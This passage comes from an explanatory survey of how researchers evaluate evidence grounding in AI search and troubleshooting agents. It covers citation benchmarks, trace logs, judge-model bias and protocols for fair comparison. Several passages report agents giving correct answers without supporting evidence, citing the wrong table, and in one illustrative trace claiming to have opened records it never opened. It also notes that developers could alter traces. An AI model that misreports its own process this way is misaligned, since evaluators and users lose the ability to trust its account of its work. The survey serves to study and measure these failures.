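Both models received the pages at full resolution, so image quality doesn't explain it. The open models received smaller images, which may explain part of their low scores. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8.

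Imprecisely drawn boxes don't explain many of the failures either. Ma and colleagues sorted each model's failures into wrong answers, wrong pages, wrong elements on the right page, and imprecise boxes around the right element. Imprecise boxes made up only 1.0% to 5.0% of a model's failures, compared with 34.8% to 51.7% for wrong pages and wrong elements together. Even if one model had both the highest share of imprecise boxes and the lowest share of wrong pages and elements, imprecise boxes would account for only about one in eight of the failures where its answer was right. Qwen3.6-Plus cited only half of the pages with crucial evidence, while GPT-5.4 cited 83%.

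One of the wrong elements was easy to mistake for the right one. The question was about the hourly rates in a contract's optional extension years. GPT-5.4 gave the correct rates, starting at $170 for the technical lead, but drew its box around a different price table, which starts at $145. A reader who checked the boxed table would conclude that the correct answer was wrong.

SAA is less strict than its name suggests, because a citation can pass on the judge's rating alone. For a question about niobium dioxide, Gemini 2.5 Pro found only half of the crucial elements but passed because the judge rated the support 4. GPT-5.4's average recall was 31%, so it can have reached a recall of 0.6 on at most 52% of the questions. At least 7 of its 59 points therefore came from the judge's rating alone. The real number is probably much higher, since many questions require full recall.

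### Naming the cause without the investigation

DataTrace counts what an agent opened as evidence, whether or not the agent cited it. Evidence recall is the share of objects on the reference path that the agent inspected, according to its tool-call log, with a threshold of 0.5.

In the case with the outdated exchange rates, one agent inspects all three tables on the path and names the exchange-rate table as the cause. Another reads only the dashboard figure and the build log and then names the same table. Kwok and colleagues give the second agent a recall of 1/3. The recall should be 0 because neither object it read is on the path, but the agent fails the evidence test with either value.

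Seven proprietary models each attempted 64 tasks twice. On average, a model named the right cause in 48% of attempts, and 18% of its right answers were unsupported. Average grounded accuracy, which counts only supported right answers, was 40%. Requiring supporting evidence lowered every model's score but did not change their ranking.

All of the unsupported answers came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test, where 75 of 326 right answers were unsupported. When the output was wrong but nothing had visibly failed, all 105 right answers were supported. An agent can sometimes work out the cause from the error message alone. When a column has been renamed, for example, the message includes the missing column's name, so the agent doesn't need to open the table where the name changed. In an earlier pilot, GPT-5 named the right cause in every renamed-column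 case, but 92% of its answers were unsupported.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding benchmark, with 754 faults in two test applications, an online shop called OnlineBoutique and a larger ticket service called TrainTicket. An agent has to name the faulty component and the type of fault. It queries a recording of the broken system, so every agent sees the same incident.

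The reference for each case is a list of facts joined by "and" and "or". For the ledger, it would be "(P-317 and P-341) or M-03". The evidence is complete only if the whole expression is true, so a system can pass by finding both P-317 and P-341, or by finding M-03. Wang and colleagues also calculate partial credit, where "and" takes the average of its parts and "or" takes the highest. A system that found only P-317 would get 0.5.

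They report how often the answer and the evidence disagree. The last two columns of this table follow from their figures:

| Model and application | Right answer | Right answer, incomplete evidence | Wrong answer, complete evidence | Grounded accuracy | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 68% | 33.1% | 3.9% | 35% | 49% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 68% | 29.4% | 1.5% | 39% | 43% |
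| Qwen3.5-27B, OnlineBoutique | 72% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 42% | 9.2% | 21.7% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 25% | 3.9% | 18.1% | 21% | 16% |

On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 leads the much smaller Qwen3-14B by 26 points on answer accuracy but by only 2 on grounded accuracy. GPT-5 tends to reach the right answer but stop before collecting all the evidence. Qwen3-14B collects complete evidence more often (55% of cases against GPT-5's 39%), but about two in five of those investigations end in a wrong answer.

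A right answer with incomplete evidence might only mean that the reference left out a valid route. To check this, Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations by three of the models:

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped at a telling error message or event and didn't trace it to its source | 73% |
| The agent guessed from evidence that fitted more than one fault | 22% |
| The agent established the cause by a valid route that the reference lacked | 5% |

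Missing routes are therefore a small part of the problem. Because the sample was only 100, their true share could be as high as about 11%, but even that would account for less than 4 of GPT-5's 33 points.

Other studies have found the same pattern. According to Kwok and colleagues, OpenRCA 2.0 reports that a large share of its correct identifications are ungrounded. They also cite *AgentLens* (2026), which found that 0.5% to 23.2% of the coding-agent runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, reached a working fix by a chaotic or unverified process.

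The rates aren't comparable across benchmarks, because DataTrace requires half of the path and Cloud-OpsBench requires a complete route. The 18% on DataTrace and GPT-5's 49% on Cloud-OpsBench therefore don't show that agents are more careful with databases than with cloud services.

### Training on the evidence score

An evidence score can also serve as a training signal. Kwok and colleagues first had a 30-billion-parameter model imitate good investigations, in which the agent had inspected the reference path. They then tried reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the better ones. Each method had its own set of test cases:

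| | Right cause | Grounded accuracy | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 22.8% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| After imitation | 34.1% | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 24.4% | 16.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 34.7% | 5.4% |

Imitation raised accuracy by 11 points but did not change grounded accuracy, so the net gain consisted entirely of correct but unsupported answers. Someone who scored only the answers would have preferred imitation.

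During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task 12 times. A right answer earned a reward that grew with evidence recall, and blaming a decoy was penalized. Training then reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for the same task. This works only if some of the right answers have good evidence and others don't. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, almost never inspected the path when it solved the renamed-column cases, so training had almost no better attempts to reinforce. Its unsupported share hardly changed, from 27.6% before training to 26.3% after.

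The evidence reward explains only part of the improvement. As a control, Kwok and colleagues rewarded correct answers alone. On renamed columns, this cut the unsupported share from 62% to 29%, compared with 21% when the reward included evidence. This is surprising because the search agents in the previous section didn't cite noticeably better after training on correct answers. One possible reason is that an agent often has to open the right table to find the right cause, whereas a wrong citation doesn't lower its reward.

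I'm also cautious about the size of the effect. The reward doesn't penalize opening more objects, so a model can raise its recall by inspecting everything. After the researchers' wider training procedure, a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, improved its grounded accuracy on the benchmark's fixed test set only from 50.8% to 52.8%, a difference of two cases.

### Whether a skilled solver needs all the evidence

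An experienced engineer who reads that a column is missing may know at once what happened. It seems unfair to mark the engineer's answer as unsupported because they didn't open every table on the path, and the same could be true for a capable model.

This objection has some merit. The largest group in the Cloud-OpsBench audit had stopped at a message that, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, often points strongly to the right fault. Their references contain the full chain from symptom to mechanism to support reports and repairs, but an agent needs less than that to name the cause.

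Gains in evidence also bring much smaller gains in right answers. Wang and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 in a simple loop and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On TrainTicket, switching from the loop to Codex raised the share of cases with complete evidence from 38% to 81%, and the share of right answers from 55% to 67%. Codex used about 1.6 times as many tokens as the loop. On OnlineBoutique, the gains were 15 percentage points for evidence and 5 for answers, with 2.3 times the tokens.

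Even the evidence that agents inspect may affect their answers less than the scores suggest. In a small pilot, Kwok and colleagues blanked out each object on the path when the agent first opened it. Of the 17 cases in which the agent had originally answered correctly with enough evidence, the answer changed in only two. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere, but a passing evidence score doesn't prove that an agent used the evidence it opened.

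The objection is much weaker where the evidence fits several causes. In one TrainTicket case, an agent correctly reported that a service was using the wrong port for its database. It had seen that connections to port 34001 were refused, but it never looked up which port the database used (3306). The connections would also have been refused if the database had stopped running. In an OnlineBoutique case, the agent blamed a deliberate delay in the code after seeing response times rise from 2 to 4,004 milliseconds. It never opened the code, and a slow network could have produced similar times. Both agents had a list of possible faults to choose from, which makes a good guess easier.

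The evaluator should accept evidence that rules out the other plausible answers, and require the full path only when someone needs it, for example to make the repair. To test whether a clue is enough, the evaluator can build a second case with the same clue but a different cause. In the port example, the evaluator would leave the port unchanged and stop the database. An agent that blames the port in both cases was guessing. If no realistic second case exists, the clue was enough, and the reference path requires more evidence than necessary.

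## Comparing systems with and without structured traces

DataTrace and Cloud-OpsBench score what an agent opened, so they need a log of its tool calls. Many systems don't provide one. A commercial research tool may return only a few paragraphs with links, while a team that built its own agent can save every search and result. An evaluator who compares the two systems has to make sure neither gains an advantage just from the records it keeps.

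### What a trace proves

Suppose a system answers £600 to the ledger question and cites P-317 and P-341. Its structured trace has five entries:

| Step | Entry | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A search for "Northfield March" returns previews of P-317, P-341 and P-352, with payee, date and amount | The search program returned these previews |
| 2 | The system opens P-352 and receives the full record | The system requested P-352 and the tool supplied it |
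| 3 | The system opens P-341 and receives the full record | The same for P-341 |
| 4 | The model writes "I opened both roof payments and added them" | The model wrote this sentence |
| 5 | The model answers £600, citing P-317 and P-341 | The model made these citations |

The system opened the decoy, P-352, instead of P-317, so the sentence in step 4 is false. But the trace doesn't show where the £480 came from, because the preview of P-317 and the full record of P-352 both contain that amount. If the system took it from the preview, the citation is right, even though it read the wrong record in full. To find out, the evaluator would have to change one of the two amounts and run the system again.

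Material that reaches a model often has no visible effect. *Delivered, Not Used* tracked the notes that three memory systems supplied to a coding agent over 8,000 runs. On average, the agent acted on 0.4% to 4.1% of the notes in a delivery, depending on the memory system. Most of the notes were irrelevant, but the agent also left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, meaning it didn't act on them, look up a fuller version or mention them.

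The researchers could not get these figures from the log alone, because an agent that runs a test recommended by a note may have planned the test already. They used a judge model to compare each note with everything else the agent could see at the time. The judge also had to read far ahead, because for 52% of the notes that the agent acted on, the first such action came after the step in which the note arrived. The verdicts are still observational, since the researchers did not rerun the tasks with single notes removed. If a note led the agent to leave a file alone without any visible sign, the judge would probably count the note as unused.

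### Who wrote the record

In the ledger trace, the software that runs the tools wrote steps 1 to 3, and the model wrote the text in steps 4 and 5. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues classify the links in a trace by origin:

- The software around the model emits an *instrumented* link automatically, such as "this search returned P-317".
- A person or a model adds an *inferred* link afterwards, such as "P-317 supports the total".
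- The system asserts a *declared* link itself, by citing a source or describing its own reasoning.

Declared links are the weakest. An evaluator can check an instrumented link against the log, but an inferred link is a judgement. The survey therefore advises against reporting a single accuracy figure for a trace that mixes these types of link.

*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes stricter rules for what can show that an agent did something. The agent's own output, tool receipts, changes in system state, calculations and human sign-offs can count. The user's message, retrieved documents and policy texts cannot, although an evaluator may cite them as context. The result of a tool call counts only together with the call that produced it. By these rules, the request to open P-317 and the tool's reply can together show that the system opened it, but the text of P-317 can't, however well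 it supports the £480. A judge model's opinion never counts as proof, even if a panel of judges agrees. These rules are conventions, not findings, but they give an evaluator a clear basis for deciding which log entries to accept.

Even an automatic log may record only what the agent asked for. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a logged command doesn't prove the command ran. Its software separately records operating system events, such as programs starting and files opening. It links a command to a program only if exactly one recorded program fits, and otherwise leaves the link blank. The link can still be wrong if the software misses the true program and records a similar one. A record that the agent opened a ledger file also doesn't show which lines it read.

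Independent recording also slows the system down. Across three test workloads, the version of ExecWeave that works on any operating system raised the median running time by 62% to 409%. If the evaluation has a time limit, the evaluator should record every system or none, because otherwise the recorded systems have less time to work.

A developer could also edit a trace before handing it over. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logs from logs that reveal tampering, and found that the descriptions of the systems they surveyed did not establish that any of them kept the second kind. An evaluator who relies on a developer's trace is therefore trusting the developer not to have altered it.

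### What a trace leaves out

Trace completeness is the share of what happened that the trace contains. If $O$ is the set of events that occurred and $T$ the set that the trace records, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|T \cap O|}{|O|}.$$

Nobody can count $O$ from the trace itself. Wang and colleagues found no agreed measure of completeness, and suggest running the system inside a reference set-up that logs everything. For the ledger, the evaluator could serve the records from their own server. If the server logs 20 opened records and the system's trace lists 17 of them, completeness is 0.85 for that kind of event. The trace may still lack other kinds entirely, such as the notes an agent kept from an earlier session.

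A gap in the trace can make a good run and a bad run look identical. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that repair a server's encryption setting. In one run, a later rollback undoes the repair. If the log records only the repair, no judge can tell the runs apart, however capable. The researchers collected 398 pairs of runs in which one run met a requirement and the other broke it. Removing one kind of information, such as whether an agent received a message or whether a repair lasted, made 328 of the pairs identical. Restoring it made 321 of those pairs distinguishable again.

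The researchers removed the information on which the difference depended, so the 82% in this experiment is not an estimate for ordinary logs. Annotators could not reach a verdict on 29 of 360 natural logs (8%). The researchers marked such cases "undetermined" instead of guessing, and citation evaluators should do the same.

The most useful place to record is between the agent's software and the model. *Delivered, Not Used* put its recorder there and saved every request as the model received it. This captures text that the software inserts without saving in its own history, and shows whether a note arrived whole or cut short. It also helps with long runs, in which many agents shorten their history to make room. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that a replay from the log is no longer a valid causal test once the history has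 been shortened, because the log doesn't show what was still in the model's context.

### How comparisons become unfair

The most common mistake is to score what one system opened against what another system cited. Turali and colleagues compared PANINI-DR, their own research agent, with seven other systems. For PANINI-DR and its closest rival, SLEUTH, they measured both quantities. On FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each draw on 2 to 15 articles, the average shares of relevant pages were:

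| System | Found | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| PANINI-DR | 0.945 | 0.774 |
| SLEUTH | 0.820 | 0.586 |

A page counts as found if any of it appeared in what the system received. PANINI-DR leads SLEUTH by 0.13 on pages found (0.945 to 0.820) and by 0.19 on pages cited (0.774 to 0.586). If PANINI-DR had a trace and SLEUTH returned only text, a careless evaluator would compare PANINI-DR's score for pages found with SLEUTH's score for pages cited and report a lead of 0.36. If only SLEUTH had a trace, the same mistake would make SLEUTH appear to win by 0.820 to 0.774.

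Reading free text too generously is harder to notice. Suppose a text-only system writes that it relied on "two payments to Northfield in March, £600 in all". A reader who knows the reference evidence will probably read this as P-317 and P-341, although it fits P-352 and P-341 equally well. But a system that has to give record numbers gets no credit for P-317 if it mistypes it as P-371. Whoever turns the prose into fields should therefore not see the reference evidence. The evaluator can also rewrite the structured system's citations as prose and put them through the same process. If that system's score rises, the process is too lenient.

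Another mistake is to count a missing trace as zero. One of the eight systems, Re-TRAC, saves its citations but not the output of its tools. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test whose questions describe something through detailed clues, Re-TRAC answered 39.3% of the questions correctly. When Turali and colleagues also required the answer to be recoverable from saved evidence, its score fell to 14.0%, while no other system lost more than 3.4 points. The missing tool output probably explains much of the difference.

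A score of zero is fair if the system retrieved no evidence, because it then has none to show. HyMem, another of the eight systems, can answer without searching, and did so on 154 of the FRAMES questions. Before assigning a score, the evaluator has to find out whether evidence is missing because the system never retrieved it or for some other reason. Bousetouane's rules separate these cases by never counting an unknown result as a pass and never counting the evaluator's own failures against the agent.

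### How judges react to a trace

Judges can also assess the same work differently when it comes with a trace. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five judge models and 19 tasks. In each task, a user asks for a restaurant that meets several criteria, such as a low price and good service. The judge sees the candidate restaurants, excerpts from real reviews, and an assistant's recommendation, which it must accept or reject. Each task has a correct recommendation and one that breaks exactly one criterion, and the evidence always includes a review that reveals the error.

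The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied the trace, which was either absent, a four-step summary, a walk through every criterion, or a longer version with an added claim that the criterion the wrong recommendation breaks had been double-checked. They also varied whether each review included its restaurant's name. They ran each combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgements.

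Longer traces didn't help errors get through. The judges rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level. But they also rejected more of the correct ones, with the average rising from 39% without a trace to 60% with the longest trace when the reviews had no names. The individual judges differed a lot:

| Judge | No names: no trace | No names: longest trace | With names: no trace | With names: longest trace |
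|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% | about flat | about flat |

Each step to a longer trace multiplied the odds of rejecting correct work by 1.44, though the increases for the two Opus models could be due to chance. When restaurant names were missing, the judge wrote in about 60% of its wrongful rejections that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this complaint and cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two thirds. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the judge treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it.

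A judge that rejects more correct answers when they come with a structured trace could easily distort a comparison. Suppose two systems each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge catches every wrong answer. If it rejects 39% of the correct answers from the system without a trace and 60% of those from the system with one, the systems score about 43 and 28, a 15-point gap caused entirely by the presentation.

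The experiment's traces were templated accounts of checking rather than logs of tool calls, and a plain log may affect judges differently. The errors were simple and always visible, so the results don't show whether a trace can hide a subtle error. The two judges that barely reacted come from the same developer, so it's unclear what makes a judge robust.

Traces can also change which step a judge blames for an error. In a study by He and colleagues, judges had to identify which step of a coding agent's run had gone wrong, and they systematically shifted the blame when they could see the later steps.

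### What each level of access allows

The less an evaluator can see of a system, the fewer tests are possible:

| What the evaluator has | What the evaluator can test |
|---|---|
| The text of the answer | The answer, and support if the text names sources that the evaluator can open |
| Citations in a fixed form | Also evidence recall and precision |
| A trace from the developer | Also what the system reports having retrieved and opened |
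| Tools and documents under the evaluator's control | Also what the tools really returned, and how the answer changes when the evidence does |
| Output probabilities or the model's internals | Also context attribution or activation patching |

An evaluator can compare two systems only on tests that can be run on both. If one is a commercial tool that searches the web on its own servers and the other is an open agent, the main comparison has to use their answers and citations. The evaluator can still use the open agent's trace to find out why it fails.

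### A protocol for mixed systems

The following steps avoid most of these problems:

1. Ask every system for citations in the same fixed form, and score these before looking at any trace.
2. Where possible, run the search and document tools outside the systems and log every request and reply there.
3. Run the same alteration tests on every system, with the same edited records.
4. Report scores that depend on traces separately, and only for the systems that have them.
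5. Hide the identity of the system from the judges.

For the ledger, the fixed form would have fields for the payee, date, amount and purpose of each payment. It can also include the record number, but the main score should use only fields available to every system. Suppose only one system's export has record numbers. If its citations were matched by number and the other system's by attributes, only the other system's citations could be mistakenly matched to doubles such as P-352.

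Evaluators can get a partial trace even from a system that returns only text if they run its tools outside the system. Turali and colleagues gave all eight systems the same language model, document collections and search service, and the seven rival systems reached the search service through a shared gateway. A gateway can log what it returned to each system, but not what the agent's software then passed to the model.

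An evaluator who controls the documents can also run the alteration tests on a system that produces no trace, since the tests only require seeing how the answer changes. This makes them the fairest way to compare how different systems use evidence. The evaluator should choose the edits beforehand, because basing them on one system's citations would test that system more thoroughly than the others.

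To hide a system's identity, the evaluator should delete its name, remove the trace, put all the citations in the same layout and shuffle the order. To check whether this worked, the evaluator can ask a judge to guess which of two systems wrote each answer. If the judge is right much more than half the time, something still identifies the system. It's also worth giving the judge some answers known to be correct, each written once in every system's style. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking how often a judge rejects correct work, and a difference in that rate between styles would reveal the bias they measured.

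### Whether the form changes the behaviour

Asking for citations in a fixed form can change how a system works. If the form requires the purpose of each payment, the system has to read the notes, and may then notice that P-352 is for gutters. Its score will then be higher than in ordinary use, where nobody asks it for the purpose. The form can also hurt performance if it distracts the system from the question or conflicts with a citation style the system learned in training.

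The evaluator can measure the form's effect by running each system on the same questions with and without it. Suppose that out of 200 questions, a system answers 14 correctly only without the form and 6 correctly only with it. The form appears to lower accuracy by 4 percentage points. But if it had no effect, a split at least this uneven among the 20 questions where the results differed would happen about 12% of the time, so the evidence is weak. Changes in the number of searches and opened records may be detectable with fewer questions, and the evaluator can count these for any system that uses the external tools.

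The effect of requiring a structured trace on one system's answer score matters less than whether the effect differs between systems. If the requirement lowers both systems' scores by 4 points, their ranking stays the same, but if it lowers only one system's score by 4 points, the evaluator should report the answer scores from the runs without the trace.

Another option is to ask for the citations in a second message, after the system has answered. The form then can't affect the answer. But the system may post-rationalize by looking for records that fit what it has already written. This method is therefore better for testing whether the system can identify the right record than for testing which records it used.

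### When some of the evidence is missing

Suppose System A's evidence is readable on all 100 questions and passes on 70. System B's evidence is readable on only 60, because some of its links are dead and some of its logs broke off, and it passes on 45 of them. The ranking depends on what the evaluator does with the other 40:

| Treatment of the 40 questions | System A | System B | Apparent leader |
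|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70% | 45% | A |
| Leave them out for B | 70% | 75% | B |
| Count them as passes | 70% | 85% | B |

The honest result is a range. If $s$ is the number of passes that the evaluator has confirmed, $m$ the number of questions with missing evidence and $n$ the number of all questions, then

$$\frac{s}{n} \le \text{true pass rate} \le \frac{s+m}{n}.$$

System B's range is 45% to 85%. System A's 70% lies inside it, so either system could rank higher. B is ahead if its evidence would pass on more than 25 of the 40 missing questions, and behind if it would pass on fewer.

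Evidence is rarely missing at random, so the 75% for B may be a poor estimate. Hard questions tend to produce long runs, which are more likely to overflow a log. It is fairer to compare both systems on the 60 questions where B's evidence is readable than to leave the rest out for B alone. If A passes on 48 of those 60, it leads by 80% to 75%, but the order could be different on the remaining questions.

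The best remedy is to recover some of the missing evidence. Suppose the evaluator picks 20 of the 40 questions at random, finds archived copies of the pages by hand, and B's evidence passes on 16. B now has 61 confirmed passes and 20 unknowns, so the range of its possible scores narrows to 61% to 81%. That range still includes the other system's 70%, but because the sample is random, it can also be used to estimate how B would do on the 20 unchecked questions. The systems would be equal if B's evidence passed on 25 of the 40, but in that case a random sample of 20 would contain 16 or more passes only about 2% of the time. B is therefore probably ahead on these 100 questions, with an estimated score of 77%.

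When both systems have unknowns, the evaluator should calculate the range of the difference between them. If A had 66 confirmed passes and 10 unknowns, its pass rate would be between 66% and 76%. Its lead over the original System B would then be between −19 and +31 percentage points.

### PANINI-DR and seven other systems

The comparison by Turali and colleagues is a good real case, because the eight systems keep very different records. Its evidence score is called observed support. Let $c_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is correct and $s_i$ be 1 if every checkable part of the answer is recoverable from the system's saved evidence. Over $N$ questions,

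$$\text{observed support} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i s_i.$$

This measure is structured like grounded accuracy, but its evidence test is weaker. The test checks only whether the text of the answer appears in the saved material, so a page that mentions the right name for an unrelated reason can pass.

The saved material consisted mainly of what the search and reading tools had returned, and the scorer ignored the agents' own notes. The records still differed between systems, since the search results saved for Open Deep Search were summaries written by a model. If a system had recorded only a document's ID number, the scorer looked up the text. This helps systems that save little, but it can credit them with passages they never received.

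A program used fixed rules to match answers to the evidence. It allowed for different ways of writing names, numbers and dates, but required whole words to match. If an answer had at least four significant words, one could be missing from the evidence. The program was lenient with bare numbers, which could match anywhere in the evidence. To check the program, a person and a model separately reviewed 96 of its decisions, half passes and half failures, and both agreed with it every time. Its true error rate could still be about 3%, and the sample covered only three of the eight systems.

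Four of the systems show how much the scores differ:

| System | BrowseComp-Plus: correct | BrowseComp-Plus: observed support | FRAMES: correct | FRAMES: observed support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANINI-DR | 73.3% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 66.1% |
| SLEUTH | 57.3% | 54.0% | 77.2% | 55.2% |
| HyMem | 48.7% | 46.7% | 70.8% | 36.7% |
| Re-TRAC | 39.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 46.1% |

Turali and colleagues then checked whether the looked-up documents had affected the result. They removed all text they had obtained only by looking up an identifier and rescored seven systems on BrowseComp-Plus. They could not rescore Re-TRAC because it had saved no tool output. None of the seven scores changed. PANINI-DR still scored 70.7% and SLEUTH 54.0%, a gap of 16.7 points (95% interval 8.7 to 24.7).

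So the lead on BrowseComp-Plus doesn't come from reconstructed text. But the evidence test barely changes that lead. PANINI-DR was already ahead by 24 of the 150 questions on correct answers alone, and requiring evidence raised this to 25. On FRAMES, requiring evidence widened the gap from 1.9 points to 10.9.

Part of the wider gap on FRAMES seems to come from the matching rule. In a separate check, a model judged whether each system's evidence supported its claims, and Turali and colleagues rebuilt the answers from the supported claims only. This check accepts paraphrases, which the matching program mostly rejects. On this check, PANINI-DR scored 73.2% on FRAMES and SLEUTH scored 67.1%, which narrowed the gap to about 6 points. The researchers built PANINI-DR themselves and reconstructed SLEUTH from its published prompts, which is also relevant to the comparison.

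Another of their tests is useful for comparing any systems that keep different records. They gave the same language model the saved evidence of four systems and had it answer the questions from that evidence alone, with the option to decline. On BrowseComp-Plus, the model scored 62.7% with PANINI-DR's evidence and 55.3% with the next best, Omni-Decision's. The format of a trace matters less in this test because the same model reads all the evidence. However, the researchers did not equalise the amount of evidence, so a system that saves more may have an advantage.

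PANINI-DR also records its calculations. When asked how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed, it found her birth date and the date of the signing, and calculated that she was 51. That number was on none of the pages it opened, so it didn't count under observed support. Turali and colleagues wrote a program to check the recorded inputs and repeat such calculations, which raised PANINI-DR's score on FRAMES from 66.1% to 72.3%. They report this figure only for PANINI-DR, because the other systems don't record their calculations in a comparable form. Comparing 72.3% with SLEUTH's 55.2% would penalise SLEUTH for correct calculations it didn't record.
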